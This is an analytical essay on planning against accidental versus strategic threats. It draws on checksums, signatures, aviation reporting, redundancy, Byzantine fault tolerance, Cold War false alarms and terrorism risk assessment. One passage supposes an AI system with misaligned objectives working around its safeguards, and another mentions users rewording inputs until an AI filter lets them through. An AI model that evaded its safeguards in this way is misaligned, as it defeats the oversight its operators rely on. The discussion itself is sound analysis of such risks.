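# Defending against strategic adversaries and against error-prone actors in security planning

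## Two kinds of dangerous actor and how planning treats them

Security planning tries to keep people, organisations and machines from doing serious harm. Some would do harm only by mistake, while others pursue an aim that requires getting past safeguards. A safeguard that works well against mistakes can be worthless against an opponent who studies it. A checksum, for example, is a short number computed from a file's contents and stored or sent with the file. Anyone who later uses the file can compute the number again and compare. If a faulty disk or a noisy line has changed the contents, the two numbers will almost always differ. But a forger who alters the file can replace the old checksum with one computed from the new contents. For this reason, Shirey (2007) warns in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* that some checksums are, by themselves, poor protection against active attack.

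Many checksums are 32 bits long. If noise scrambles a file at random, the chance that the new contents match the old checksum is 1 in 2^32, or about 1 in 4.3 billion, whereas a forger who recomputes the checksum always passes. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a failure that would happen by accident once in a million times may happen every time when an attacker controls what triggers it.

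Stopping the forger takes a cryptographic signature. The signer keeps one number secret, the private key, and publishes a matching number, the public key. To sign a file, the signer's software first reduces it to a short digest, using a function for which nobody can feasibly find two files with the same digest. It then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient's software uses the public key to check that the signature matches the file. A forger can compute the digest of an altered file but cannot turn it into a valid signature without the private key. The United States government's standard for such signatures, *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023), gives their purpose as detecting unauthorised changes and confirming who signed. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, draw the same contrast with a related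 device, the message authentication code, for which sender and receiver share one secret key. Both devices rely on the forger not having the secret key, whereas a checksum relies on accidental changes rarely producing a match, which does not stop a forger who can produce one deliberately.

A signature also catches accidental corruption, because a scrambled file fails the check. It does not catch errors made before signing. If a clerk types the wrong amount into a payment file and signs it, the signature is valid and the wrong payment goes out. Signing also requires a private key, which a careless employee can lose.

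### A test for telling them apart

The two kinds of actor differ in whether they change their behaviour to get past a defence. An error-prone actor is a person, organisation or machine that can do great harm by mistake but does not try to get past the defences against it. A strategic adversary pursues a goal the defender opposes, learns about the defences and chooses its actions accordingly. For example, when banks began texting customers a code to confirm each login, thieves went to phone shops, posed as the customers and took over the phone numbers that received the codes.

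The words "in order to get past it" matter because people react to safeguards in many ways that aren't attempts to defeat them. A driver with better brakes may drive faster, and a clerk who knows that a colleague will check her figures may check them less carefully. The safeguard may even have made a mistake more likely, but neither person is trying to get past it.

The test classifies an actor relative to a particular defence, and the classification can change from one week to the next. Suppose a trader loses a large sum through an honest mistake. At that point he is an error-prone actor, and limits on trade size are a good way to contain him. If he then hides the loss by learning what the auditors check and booking his trades elsewhere, he becomes a strategic adversary with respect to the audit, even though his skills are the same and he may still hope to make the money back for his employer.

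Some behaviour falls near the line between the two kinds of actor. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed provocative inputs to an AI system out of curiosity or for amusement, and give the 2016 failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. Such users may not wish anyone harm, but by the test they are acting strategically if, when a filter blocks them, they keep changing their wording until something gets through.

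### Responsiveness, competence and hostile intent

People commonly picture an attacker as someone who adapts to the defence, is skilled, and means harm. Each of these properties can occur without the others, and a planner who infers one from another will often choose the wrong protection.

A safeguard built for accidents can also work against inept attackers. A forger might know that a payment file carries a checksum and try to recompute it, but use the wrong formula. Although he is hostile and responding to the defence, the checksum catches him just as it would catch noise. A planner cannot rely on this for long, because the forger, unlike noise, may look up the right formula or buy a tool from someone who knows it.

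A skilled official who has run a treasury's payments desk for thirty years might still approve a transfer with an extra zero. Her skill makes such errors rare, but it does not change the kind of danger she presents. If the treasury starts requiring a second signature on large transfers, she will not look for a way around the rule, and she will probably be relieved when a colleague catches her mistake. Her competence does make her errors more consequential, because institutions tend to give the most important decisions to people with records like hers.

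If she found the second signature slow and began splitting large transfers into small ones to avoid it, every payment might still be honest, but she would be getting past the defence on purpose, and the treasury would lose its protection against the extra zero. She would then be an optimiser, an actor that bears no ill will but works around obstacles to a goal. A tax adviser is another example. He has nothing against the state, but when parliament closes one loophole, he reads the new law for the next. An optimiser need not even have a mind. When a council puts a barrier across a residential street to keep through traffic out, a route-planning program that computes the fastest way across town from a map of open roads sends the same cars down the next street. Each time the council adds a barrier, the program has the same effect as a determined opponent of the traffic plan, so the council has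 to plan for it as it would for such an opponent.

A danger can also be hostile without being responsive. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry infected machines at several British hospitals. It was written to do harm, but it runs the same instructions on every machine it reaches and cannot infect one whose relevant flaw has been repaired. The people who wrote it, however, can write a new version. Whether a danger counts as responsive may therefore depend on how far ahead the planner is looking. A hospital faces a fixed program over an afternoon, but over a year it has to deal with the people who write such programs.

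The definitions rest on responsiveness alone because it determines which planning methods apply. Competence affects how strong a defence has to be, and intent affects what might work besides a stronger defence. For example, if the council builds a bypass, the route-planning program will stop sending traffic through residential streets, because its routes were never chosen to harm residents. An attacker who wants to cause harm will not accept a substitute as easily.

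### Safety and security

Engineers make roughly this distinction between safety, which in the plainest usage means protection against accidents, and security, which means protection against attack. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear matters, defines nuclear safety in its glossary as proper operating conditions, the prevention of accidents and the limiting of their consequences. It defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorised acts.

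Safety and security overlap more than the two definitions suggest. According to the same glossary, "there is not an exact distinction" between the terms, because safety in the nuclear sense covers harm from radiation whatever its cause. A saboteur who causes a release of radiation is therefore a problem for both safety and security. Qi and colleagues describe another way to distinguish the terms, by the direction of the harm. In their account, safety protects the world from the system (a self-driving car must not hit pedestrians), and security protects the system from malicious outsiders (nobody must tamper with the data that trained the car's software). Both kinds of failure often occur in one chain of events, as when an attacker takes control of the car, which is a security failure, and crashes it, which is a safety failure. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential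 framework*, compared the definitions used in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps.

Loose terms matter because different people often handle the two problems. Qi and colleagues note that states negotiated nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, and that laws and arrangements for sharing information grew apart as a result. Research funding can be split the same way. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe machine-learning systems explicitly excluded work on securing such systems against adversaries, while the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded defences against adversarial attack under a separate programme. Qi and colleagues worry that researchers may call for "safety" rules and assume that these cover attacks, while officials who read the word narrowly write rules that cover only accidents.

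Neither "safety" nor "security" fits the optimiser well. Lin and colleagues distinguish the two by intention, so they class "misaligned objectives", where a machine pursues a goal other than the one its makers meant, as a safety problem, along with software bugs. That is reasonable if the question is whether a human attacker is to blame. By the test of responsiveness, however, a machine that worked around its safeguards to reach such a goal would be a strategic adversary. Whether AI systems do this or merely make mistakes is disputed. "Safety" and "security" are therefore useful names for two professions and their tools, but an unreliable guide to which kind of actor a planner is facing.

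### Probability times harm

Both professions start from the same basic formula, in which risk is the probability of a bad event multiplied by the harm it would do:

risk = probability × harm

When several events could do harm, the planner calculates the product for each and adds the results. Each event must be listed only once, or its harm will be counted twice. The total is an average loss over many repetitions, which planners use to compare dangers and to judge whether a safeguard is worth its price.

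The checksum shows how well this can work. Suppose a bank sends a million payment files a year, noise scrambles one file in 10,000, and each undetected error costs £10,000 to fix. Without checksums, the bank should expect 100 bad files and a loss of £1 million a year. A 32-bit checksum misses about one scrambled file in 4.3 billion, so the expected loss falls to a small fraction of a penny. The bank can measure how often its lines scramble files, and installing the checksum will not change that rate.

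That calculation does not cover the forger. His chance of success depends on whether he recomputes the checksum, and he decides that after learning that there is one. The IAEA glossary also defines security risk by likelihood and consequences, but warns that likelihoods in security "are very unlikely to be quantifiable", since they usually depend on what people decide. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, go further and argue that such estimates are generally unjustified for terrorists, who research their options before choosing one. Security engineers have tended instead to plan for the worst an attacker could do.

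### What carries over

Planners usually face both error-prone actors and strategic adversaries, but they inherit most of their tools from people who were thinking about only one. They therefore have to work out which protections against one kind also work against the other.

A defence against attackers can also protect against accidents, as with the signature that also catches noise. Image-recognition software provides a less obvious example. Qi and colleagues cite 2019 work by Hendrycks and Dietterich in which a defence against deliberately doctored images made the software substantially more reliable on pictures with ordinary blemishes, even though attackers had already learned to bypass the defence. It was still worth having for safety after it had failed as security. Qi and colleagues sensibly conclude that a safeguard needs a separate assessment against each kind of danger. Critics who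 dismiss a measure because an attacker can beat it may lose good protection against accidents, and an organisation's low accident rate is very little evidence that it can withstand attackers.

Other protections against error work less well against an adversary. Redundancy, the use of several safeguards so that one can fail without disaster, loses much of its value if a single attacker can disable all of them together. The best way to divide a budget can also depend on the kind of danger. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solved the problem of sharing a limited resource among sites, assuming for simplicity that its effect at each site grows in proportion to the amount spent there. If chance picks the site, the best plan concentrates the resource on the priority sites where it does the most good, but if an adversary picks, the best plan spreads it to reduce the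 damage he could do at the most vulnerable sites. The common practice of giving each site a proportional share matches neither plan. A planner who has to guard against both dangers from one budget will have to give up some protection against each.

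## How institutions contain powerful actors who make mistakes

An airline captain can kill several hundred people with one wrong descent, but the people who design safeguards against such mistakes can count on her help. Airlines, hospitals, banks and armed forces have all relied on this kind of cooperation and developed much the same safeguards. They have someone else check the work, limit what one person can do alone, keep actions reversible for as long as they can, collect reports of near misses, and investigate accidents.

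### Checks, limits and reversible steps

In an airliner's cockpit, one pilot flies while the other checks altitude, speed and course against the plan. Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying" but now say "pilot monitoring", which makes it clearer that the job is to catch mistakes. The check works best when the two pilots get their information separately. If both read the same faulty altimeter, or the monitoring pilot takes the other's word for what the controller said, the monitoring pilot won't catch the error.

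Checks catch some mistakes, and limits on authority reduce the harm from those they miss. For example, a cap on the size of orders a trader can place without a superior's approval limits the harm even when nobody has noticed the mistake. The cap also delays large orders that were correct.

Reversible steps give people time to notice mistakes and correct them. A pilot who is too fast or off the centreline close to the runway can add power, climb away and try again, which takes a few minutes and some fuel. Procedures for landing in bad weather set a height at which the pilot must climb if the runway isn't in sight. Engineers apply a similar idea to machines, called fail-safe design. For example, when a train's brake pipe leaks, the loss of pressure applies the brakes.

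Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, recommend more than 100 strategies of this sort, drawn from engineering, medicine and other fields, to people who build software on large language models. They argue that such strategies suit new technology because they do not require a complete list of possible failures and their probabilities. For example, a safety margin in a lift cable helps whatever the unexpected load turns out to be. They put strategies against adaptive adversaries in a separate category, although they note that many good defences against attackers are also ordinary good engineering.

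### Reporting near misses

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in a storm, misunderstood a controller's clearance. They descended to 1,800 feet before it was safe and hit a mountain ridge. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier the crew of another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to pilots elsewhere.

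The airline was United, and it had also told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Linda Connell, who later ran NASA's reporting system, recalls in *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, that the FAA did not know what to do with the information. In 1975 the FAA set up its own reporting programme, but after six months it had received no reports. The pilots' union explained that the FAA could not collect the reports because it also punished pilots for breaking the rules. NASA had no such power, and in April 1976 it took over collecting them.

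The FAA gives pilots an incentive to report. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she sent NASA a written report within ten days and met the other conditions in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that she was not competent to fly, and the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years.

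Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter to clear up a point. They then send back the strip of the form with her name and the date of receipt, which she can keep as proof that she reported in time. NASA removes the identifying details from its records and destroys the original. If the report describes a hazard that should be fixed, NASA alerts whoever has the authority to fix it, but cannot order a repair itself.

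Pilots once reported blinding glare from the mirrors of an FAA-approved solar power plant in the California desert. NASA sent out an alert, the state's energy commission learned of the problem, and the plant eventually repositioned its mirrors. The case shows why regulators want reports from people who have broken no rule. According to AOPA, about 42 percent of reports involve no infraction.

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. The number of reports does not measure how dangerous flying is, because people choose whether to report, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports. Monthly reports rose from about 400 in the early days to about 8,800 in 2023, which probably reflects more flights and more willingness to report as well as any change in the hazards.

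The bargain also covers only inadvertent mistakes. A mechanic who forgot a step gains from reporting it, but one who skipped it on purpose gets no protection and has good reason to keep quiet. An airline therefore learns little about sabotage or fraud from honest reports, however many it receives. Publishing the reports openly helps other crews avoid a mistake, but it can also help someone who wants to cause one.

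### Investigated accidents and aviation's record

The Chicago Convention, an international treaty, requires the state where an aircraft accident occurs to investigate it. Investigators reconstruct the sequence of events from recorders, wreckage and interviews, and recommend changes that would have prevented the accident. They aim to prevent future accidents and leave blame to the courts. One crash can lead every airline that flies the same aircraft to change its equipment or training.

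The rate of fatal airline accidents fell by more than a third, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. In 2025 there were 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights. Eight were fatal, and 394 people on board died.

A single year's figures are weak evidence of the trend. With about six fatal accidents in an average year, chance will often move the count by two or three, and two crashes accounted for over 77 percent of the deaths in 2025. The totals also depend on which accidents are counted. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), which covers every aircraft model certified for more than 14 passengers, gives an average of 11.8 fatal accidents a year for 2020 to 2024, about twice IATA's recent average.

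Independently audited organizations seem to perform better. Airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, and other airlines had 2.55. Part of that gap must come from selection, since well-run airlines pass audits more easily. Reporting and investigation also cannot explain all of the long improvement in airline safety, because engines, navigation and collision warnings got better in the same decades. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents its reports prevented.

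The learning is also less complete than the record might suggest. IATA found that states had completed only 63 percent of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as the treaty requires. Regional figures ranged from 81 percent in the Commonwealth of Independent States to 19 percent in Africa. According to a Flight Safety Foundation count cited in the magazine Airways, investigators had released final reports on about 58 percent of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, but only about 41 percent of fatal ones.

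### How much another barrier adds

Aviation relies heavily on redundancy. An airliner has more than one engine, altimeter and pilot, and a mistake usually has to get past several barriers before anyone is hurt. Suppose three barriers each fail once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, so that one barrier's failure makes the others no more likely to fail, the chance that all three fail together is

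0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as the loss of a shared power supply or an error in the manual mechanics use to service them. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The remaining failures are still independent and add only 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, less than one in a million. The total is about one in 1,000, a thousand times the first estimate.

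| Barriers | Chance that all fail, if failures are independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a fourth barrier here would barely reduce the risk, while halving the tenth of failures that share a cause would halve it. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across oceans therefore avoid having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit. The figure of one tenth is the weakest part of the calculation, because shared causes are rare and engineers often learn of one only when it causes a failure.

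### An opponent who keeps trying

Suppose next that someone is trying to get past a single barrier, and that it fails against one attempt in 100. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and he makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.01 and n = 300, this probability is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. It reaches 50 percent after 69 attempts.

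The formula also applies to accidents, so a barrier that faces 300 honest errors has about a 95 percent chance of letting at least one through. But 300 honest errors may take years to accumulate, and the institution can repair the barrier after the first failure. The opponent decides how many attempts to make and how fast, and he can repeat any attempt that works until someone stops him.

Three independent barriers give much less protection against an attacker who can see which one stopped him. Suppose he has a 1 in 100 chance of beating each barrier on any attempt. If he must beat all three at once and learns nothing from failure, he needs a million attempts on average, and 300 attempts give him only about a 0.03 percent chance of success. If he can see which barrier stopped him, he can work on them one at a time. He then needs about 100 attempts on average for each, or 300 in all, provided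 that what beat the first barrier still works when he reaches the third. This is one reason many login pages show the same error whether the username or the password is wrong.

Catching an opponent after a failed attempt can help more than strengthening the barrier. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success, so an opponent who can make 300 attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting through. If the defender halves the chance per attempt to 1 in 200, the opponent's overall chance falls to 78 percent. If the defender instead leaves the barrier alone but has a 5 percent chance of catching and stopping the opponent after each failure, it falls to about 17 percent.

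### Machines that stop and machines that lie

Computer scientists have worked out how much more redundancy a system needs when a failed part may send the others misleading messages. Suppose several computers keep copies of the same records, and up to f of them may fail. Suppose also that the network is synchronous, meaning that messages arrive within a known time, so a computer can detect when another has stopped sending them.

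If a failed computer stops, and the others can detect this, f + 1 computers can survive f failures, so two computers can survive one. Schneider (1990) explains in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* that whatever a computer sent out before it stopped was correct, and that one working copy remains after f failures.

More computers are needed if a failed one may send anything, including different messages to different recipients. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the computers as generals camped around a city, some of whom may be traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. With unsigned messages, this takes at least 3f + 1 generals to cope with f traitors. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence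 of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) had already shown that three computers cannot tolerate one faulty one, contrary to what many people had assumed.

Three are too few because a loyal lieutenant can't always tell which of the other two is the traitor. The commander may tell the first lieutenant to attack while the second lieutenant says the commander told him to retreat. If the commander is loyal and the second lieutenant is lying, the first must attack, because he has to obey a loyal commander. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have sent the two lieutenants different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who was ordered to retreat must retreat. So a traitorous commander can make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

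A fourth general breaks the tie. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority, or retreats if there is none. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal one still has two true reports against one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. The proof that three generals cannot cope with one traitor extends to larger groups. If 3f generals could cope with f traitors, three generals could cope with one by each simulating f of them, which is impossible. A system therefore needs seven computers to tolerate two that lie, but only three to tolerate two that stop.

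Signatures reduce the number of generals needed to tolerate a given number of traitors, because they expose a commander who signs two different orders. Lamport and colleagues show that with signatures nobody can forge, loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. Even with this agreement, if users take the answer that most of the computers give, the correct computers must outnumber the faulty ones. Schneider therefore puts the minimum at 2f + 1 computers to tolerate f faulty ones.

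A "lie" of this kind can occur without malice. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a faulty device whose weak electrical signal some processors read as a 0 and others as a 1. Schneider advises designers of life-critical systems to allow for such faults, though he thinks designers of most applications can assume that failed machines simply stop.

The theorem gives strong protection against both accidents and attackers, but only while no more than f machines misbehave. Designers usually choose f from the failure rates of the parts, but an attacker can make those rates irrelevant. If all seven computers run the same program, an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to control all of them as easily as one.

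### Normal accidents and high reliability

Social scientists disagree about how much such tools can do in a large organisation. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another before anyone can intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact with the rest.

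Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, a nuclear power company and the navy's aircraft carriers, where people did dangerous work for years with very few serious failures. They credited constant training, overlapping duties, close attention to small errors, and a willingness to let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can halt flight operations. Researchers call such institutions high-reliability organisations.

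Neither theory is easy to refute. Perrow did not predict how often accidents should happen, so a long period without one does not prove him wrong. The Berkeley group chose to study organisations with good records, and others with the same habits may have failed. But the theories differ on what should happen when a complex, tightly coupled system has a near miss. On the Berkeley group's view, overlapping checks should catch the error and the organisation should learn from it, whereas on Perrow's, errors should keep occurring in unexpected ways, sometimes because of the safeguards themselves.

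### The false nuclear warnings

The warning systems of the Cold War are a hard test, because a president might have had only minutes to decide whether to launch missiles. On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, and at other command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. Software that simulated an attack was being tested on NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists still repeats that account, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion.

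Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him aboard. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was first told of some 250 missiles and then of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning President Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that satellite data had not confirmed an attack after six minutes.

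NORAD officers had foreseen part of the danger and asked for a separate computer for testing, but their superiors refused for lack of funds. In March 1980 NORAD's commander wrote that new safeguards would prevent a repetition, but less than three months later false warnings occurred again, from a different cause.

NORAD's computers continuously sent messages to the other command centres with the number of missiles detected, normally zero. The messages also confirmed that the lines were working. On 3 June 1980 some of the zeros became twos, and screens at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. The satellites and radars themselves showed nothing unusual, so commanders called off further action.

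The Pentagon blamed a computer chip worth 46 cents and the design of the messages. On 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers to find the fault, the false warning appeared again. Some bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started their engines a second time, according to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day. In July the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

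On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames. Most of what outsiders know about that night comes from Petrov's interviews.

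Perrow's theory explains well how the alarms began. A test program reached live screens, a message meant partly to show that the lines worked produced a false warning of an attack, and sunlight struck clouds at an unlucky angle. The Berkeley group's theory better explains how the alarms ended, because each time people compared the warning with another source and found that it did not fit. NORAD also learned something from 1979, since it launched no fighters in June 1980, and it finally got a separate system for testing.

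Scott Sagan, a political scientist who examined the American cases in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), sides mainly with Perrow. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless operator to avoid admitting faults in the organisation. He also thinks the alarms could have ended worse if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment, or if relations had been more strained. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* similarly warns that errors may one day combine and lead someone to believe a false alarm.

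Luck clearly played a part, although it is hard to say how much. Petrov's reasoning about five missiles would not have helped with the 2,200 reported to Brzezinski. The Soviets were also unusually nervous in 1983, having shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm. The record cannot support Brown's assurance to Carter that human safeguards left "no chance" of an irretrievable action. People caught all five alarms, including a brief false alert on 28 May 1980, but five successes in a row would happen about once in 20 even if the safeguards had a 45 percent chance of failing each time.

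### The conditions these tools need

Airlines learn from small failures because they have many of them. A confusing chart may produce dozens of reports before it causes a crash. Operators of nuclear warning systems also handle many minor false signals, but few of those test what a president would do with only minutes left to decide. Institutions in that position have to rely more on exercises and on analysis of how their safeguards could fail, and should put less trust in a clean record.

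The time available to correct a mistake can matter as much as the number of barriers against it. A pilot can abandon a landing and try again, and a bomber crew can turn back, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile. After the June 1980 false alarms, the Pentagon required NORAD's commander to judge that the country was under attack before its forces went beyond basic precautions. The rule didn't prevent false warnings, but while someone checked a warning, it let crews begin only the steps they could reverse.

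In 1980, satellites and radars exposed false attack messages caused by a faulty computer chip, because the chip did not affect those sensors. The sensors might not have provided an independent check against an opponent faking an attack, who would have tried to deceive them too and would have chosen a night when the officers on duty already expected trouble.

Airlines already face a milder version of this problem. IATA found that reports of spoofing, the transmission of false satellite-navigation signals, rose by 193 percent between 2023 and 2025. Much of it seems to come from armed forces trying to mislead drones and missiles, not airliners. Crews can fall back on other instruments, and IATA credits that redundancy with keeping flights safe. An attacker targeting the airliner itself would find out which instruments the crew falls back on and interfere with those too.

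## Why risk estimates fail when the opponent chooses

An airline cannot learn from maintenance records which instrument an attacker would interfere with. The United States government faced this problem on a much larger scale when it tried to estimate the risk of terrorist attacks with germs and toxins. In April 2004 President George W. Bush ordered assessments of the threat from biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security finished the first in January 2006 and asked the National Research Council, the arm of the National Academies that advises the government on science, to review its methods. A dispute followed over how far anyone can put a useful probability on an enemy's decision.

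### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The department set out to rank 28 biological agents, including the bacterium that causes anthrax, so that officials could see where the country's defences were weak and decide how to spend money on them. Its analysts used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which engineers had developed for machinery failures such as reactor accidents. They drew an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches wherever things could go differently. They then multiplied the probabilities of the branches along each path to get the probability of the harm at its end.

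Consider a much simplified attack path. Suppose experts estimate a 20 percent chance that a terrorist group would choose anthrax, a 50 percent chance that it could then make enough, and a 30 percent chance that it would then release the anthrax before the police intervened. The chance of the whole path is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3 percent. If the release would kill 10,000 people, the path adds 300 expected deaths to the total.

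Making the anthrax and escaping the police depend partly on luck, but the attackers decide whether to use anthrax. The department's analysts treated all three as chance events. Suppose the government buys a vaccine that would halve the deaths. In the tree, the expected deaths from anthrax fall to 150 and the figures for the other agents stay the same. But a group that heard about the vaccine might well pick another agent. Unless the experts lower the 20 percent and raise the figure for whatever the group would use instead, the tree will overstate what the vaccine achieves.

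In its 2008 final report, the National Research Council's committee concluded that, for decisions this complex, the probability of a terrorist's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Experts would supply facts about a group's resources and technology, and analysts would use them to work out what the group would do against each possible defence. The committee also objected that the experts' probabilities were based on past events, whereas terrorists look ahead and adjust their tactics to any weakness they see.

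The committee also raised objections unrelated to terrorists' choices. The department reported each agent's risk only as a share of the total, so an official could learn that one agent accounted for a tenth of the risk but not whether that meant ten deaths or ten thousand. The epidemic models were more detailed than the data on the diseases could support. The tree also had a stage for repeated attacks, although the committee thought a first attack would change every number in the tree. The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it.

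### The department's reply

DHS (2008) responded at length to a draft of the report. The committee's interim report the year before had called the same method "adequate but incomplete," and the department could not see what had changed. The department admitted one mathematical error but said this had not affected the published results. It also said that the committee had reviewed the wrong epidemic model, one that the department was considering for 2008, and that the 2006 assessment had used models of that type for only the 6 contagious agents. The department had classified the 2006 report, so outsiders could not easily settle these points.

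The department said that intelligence analysts had considered the terrorists' aims and reasoning before giving their probabilities, so the estimates already accounted for an intelligent opponent. It also said that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had accepted at a February 2007 meeting that this was possible.

The department also had a good objection to the committee's alternatives, which assume that terrorists choose the most damaging attack. Terrorists may not know which attack that is. The government had spent a decade building models of biological attacks and still could not always predict the results, and a terrorist group was unlikely to do better. Planners would therefore have to know what damage the group expected to cause, which is harder to discover than what the group is doing.

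Two risk researchers, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, polled colleagues and sent the results to the National Academies in a letter that DHS attached to its reply. The department took the poll to show that experts disagreed about the method, which was a weaker claim than that the method was right. In 2010 the two men published a fuller defence with three co-authors, one of whom, Steve Bennett, had managed the assessment. Brown and Cox quote the article as holding that "all probabilities are conditional on our current state of knowledge", so that a probability for a terrorist's choice is the same kind of thing as one for a storm or a broken pump. The article recommended expected harm as a first indicator of terrorism risk, and it used the formula

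risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × harm if it succeeds.

Planners call the three terms threat, vulnerability and consequence. Gerald Brown and Tony Cox replied to the article in 2011. Brown had sat on the committee, so the journal debate continued an argument between people who had already taken sides.

Ezell and his colleagues are right that an analyst who has thought hard about an enemy can estimate the probability that he will choose anthrax. But that estimate holds only for the defences the analyst had in mind, and the department wanted to use the assessment to decide how to change those defences. For that purpose, the committee had the better argument. The department's method is easier to justify as a way to rank dangers at one moment. The department reported that a simpler, parallel analysis had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the ranking, but two methods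 can agree because they rest on the same mistaken assumptions about the enemy.

The department said that its 2008 assessment corrected the error and added wider economic, environmental and agricultural damage. The department postponed new models of terrorists' decisions, but had planned and budgeted studies for the 2009 fiscal year. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a milder position than the 2008 committee. It kept threat, vulnerability and consequence as the framework, but warned that each term is complicated for terrorism. It recommended both expert judgement and game theory as sources of estimates where there are few historical data.

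The assessments had a limited effect on plans for responding to an attack. According to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), a review by Congress's auditors, the department had spent at least $70 million since 2004 on more than 20 assessments of such weapons. GAO found that officials had used them directly in 2 of 12 response plans and indirectly in another 7.

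### Estimates that change the danger

An estimate of an earthquake's probability has no effect on the earthquake, but an estimate of an attack's probability can change what the attacker does. In one of two examples from Brown and Cox, a defender's experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He reasons that the defender will have prepared for the top two and that the bottom two would probably fail, so he chooses the middle one. The ranking is self-defeating because the attacks it ranks as most likely will not happen. If the experts foresaw this and moved the middle attack to the top, he would choose whichever attack took its place in the middle.

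The other attacker has little idea which attack would work, so he trusts the defender's experts and attempts whatever they rank as most likely to succeed. This makes their estimate self-fulfilling, and it would be just as accurate if they had ranked the attacks at random. The experts could use the same ranking for both attackers and be right about this one but wrong about the first.

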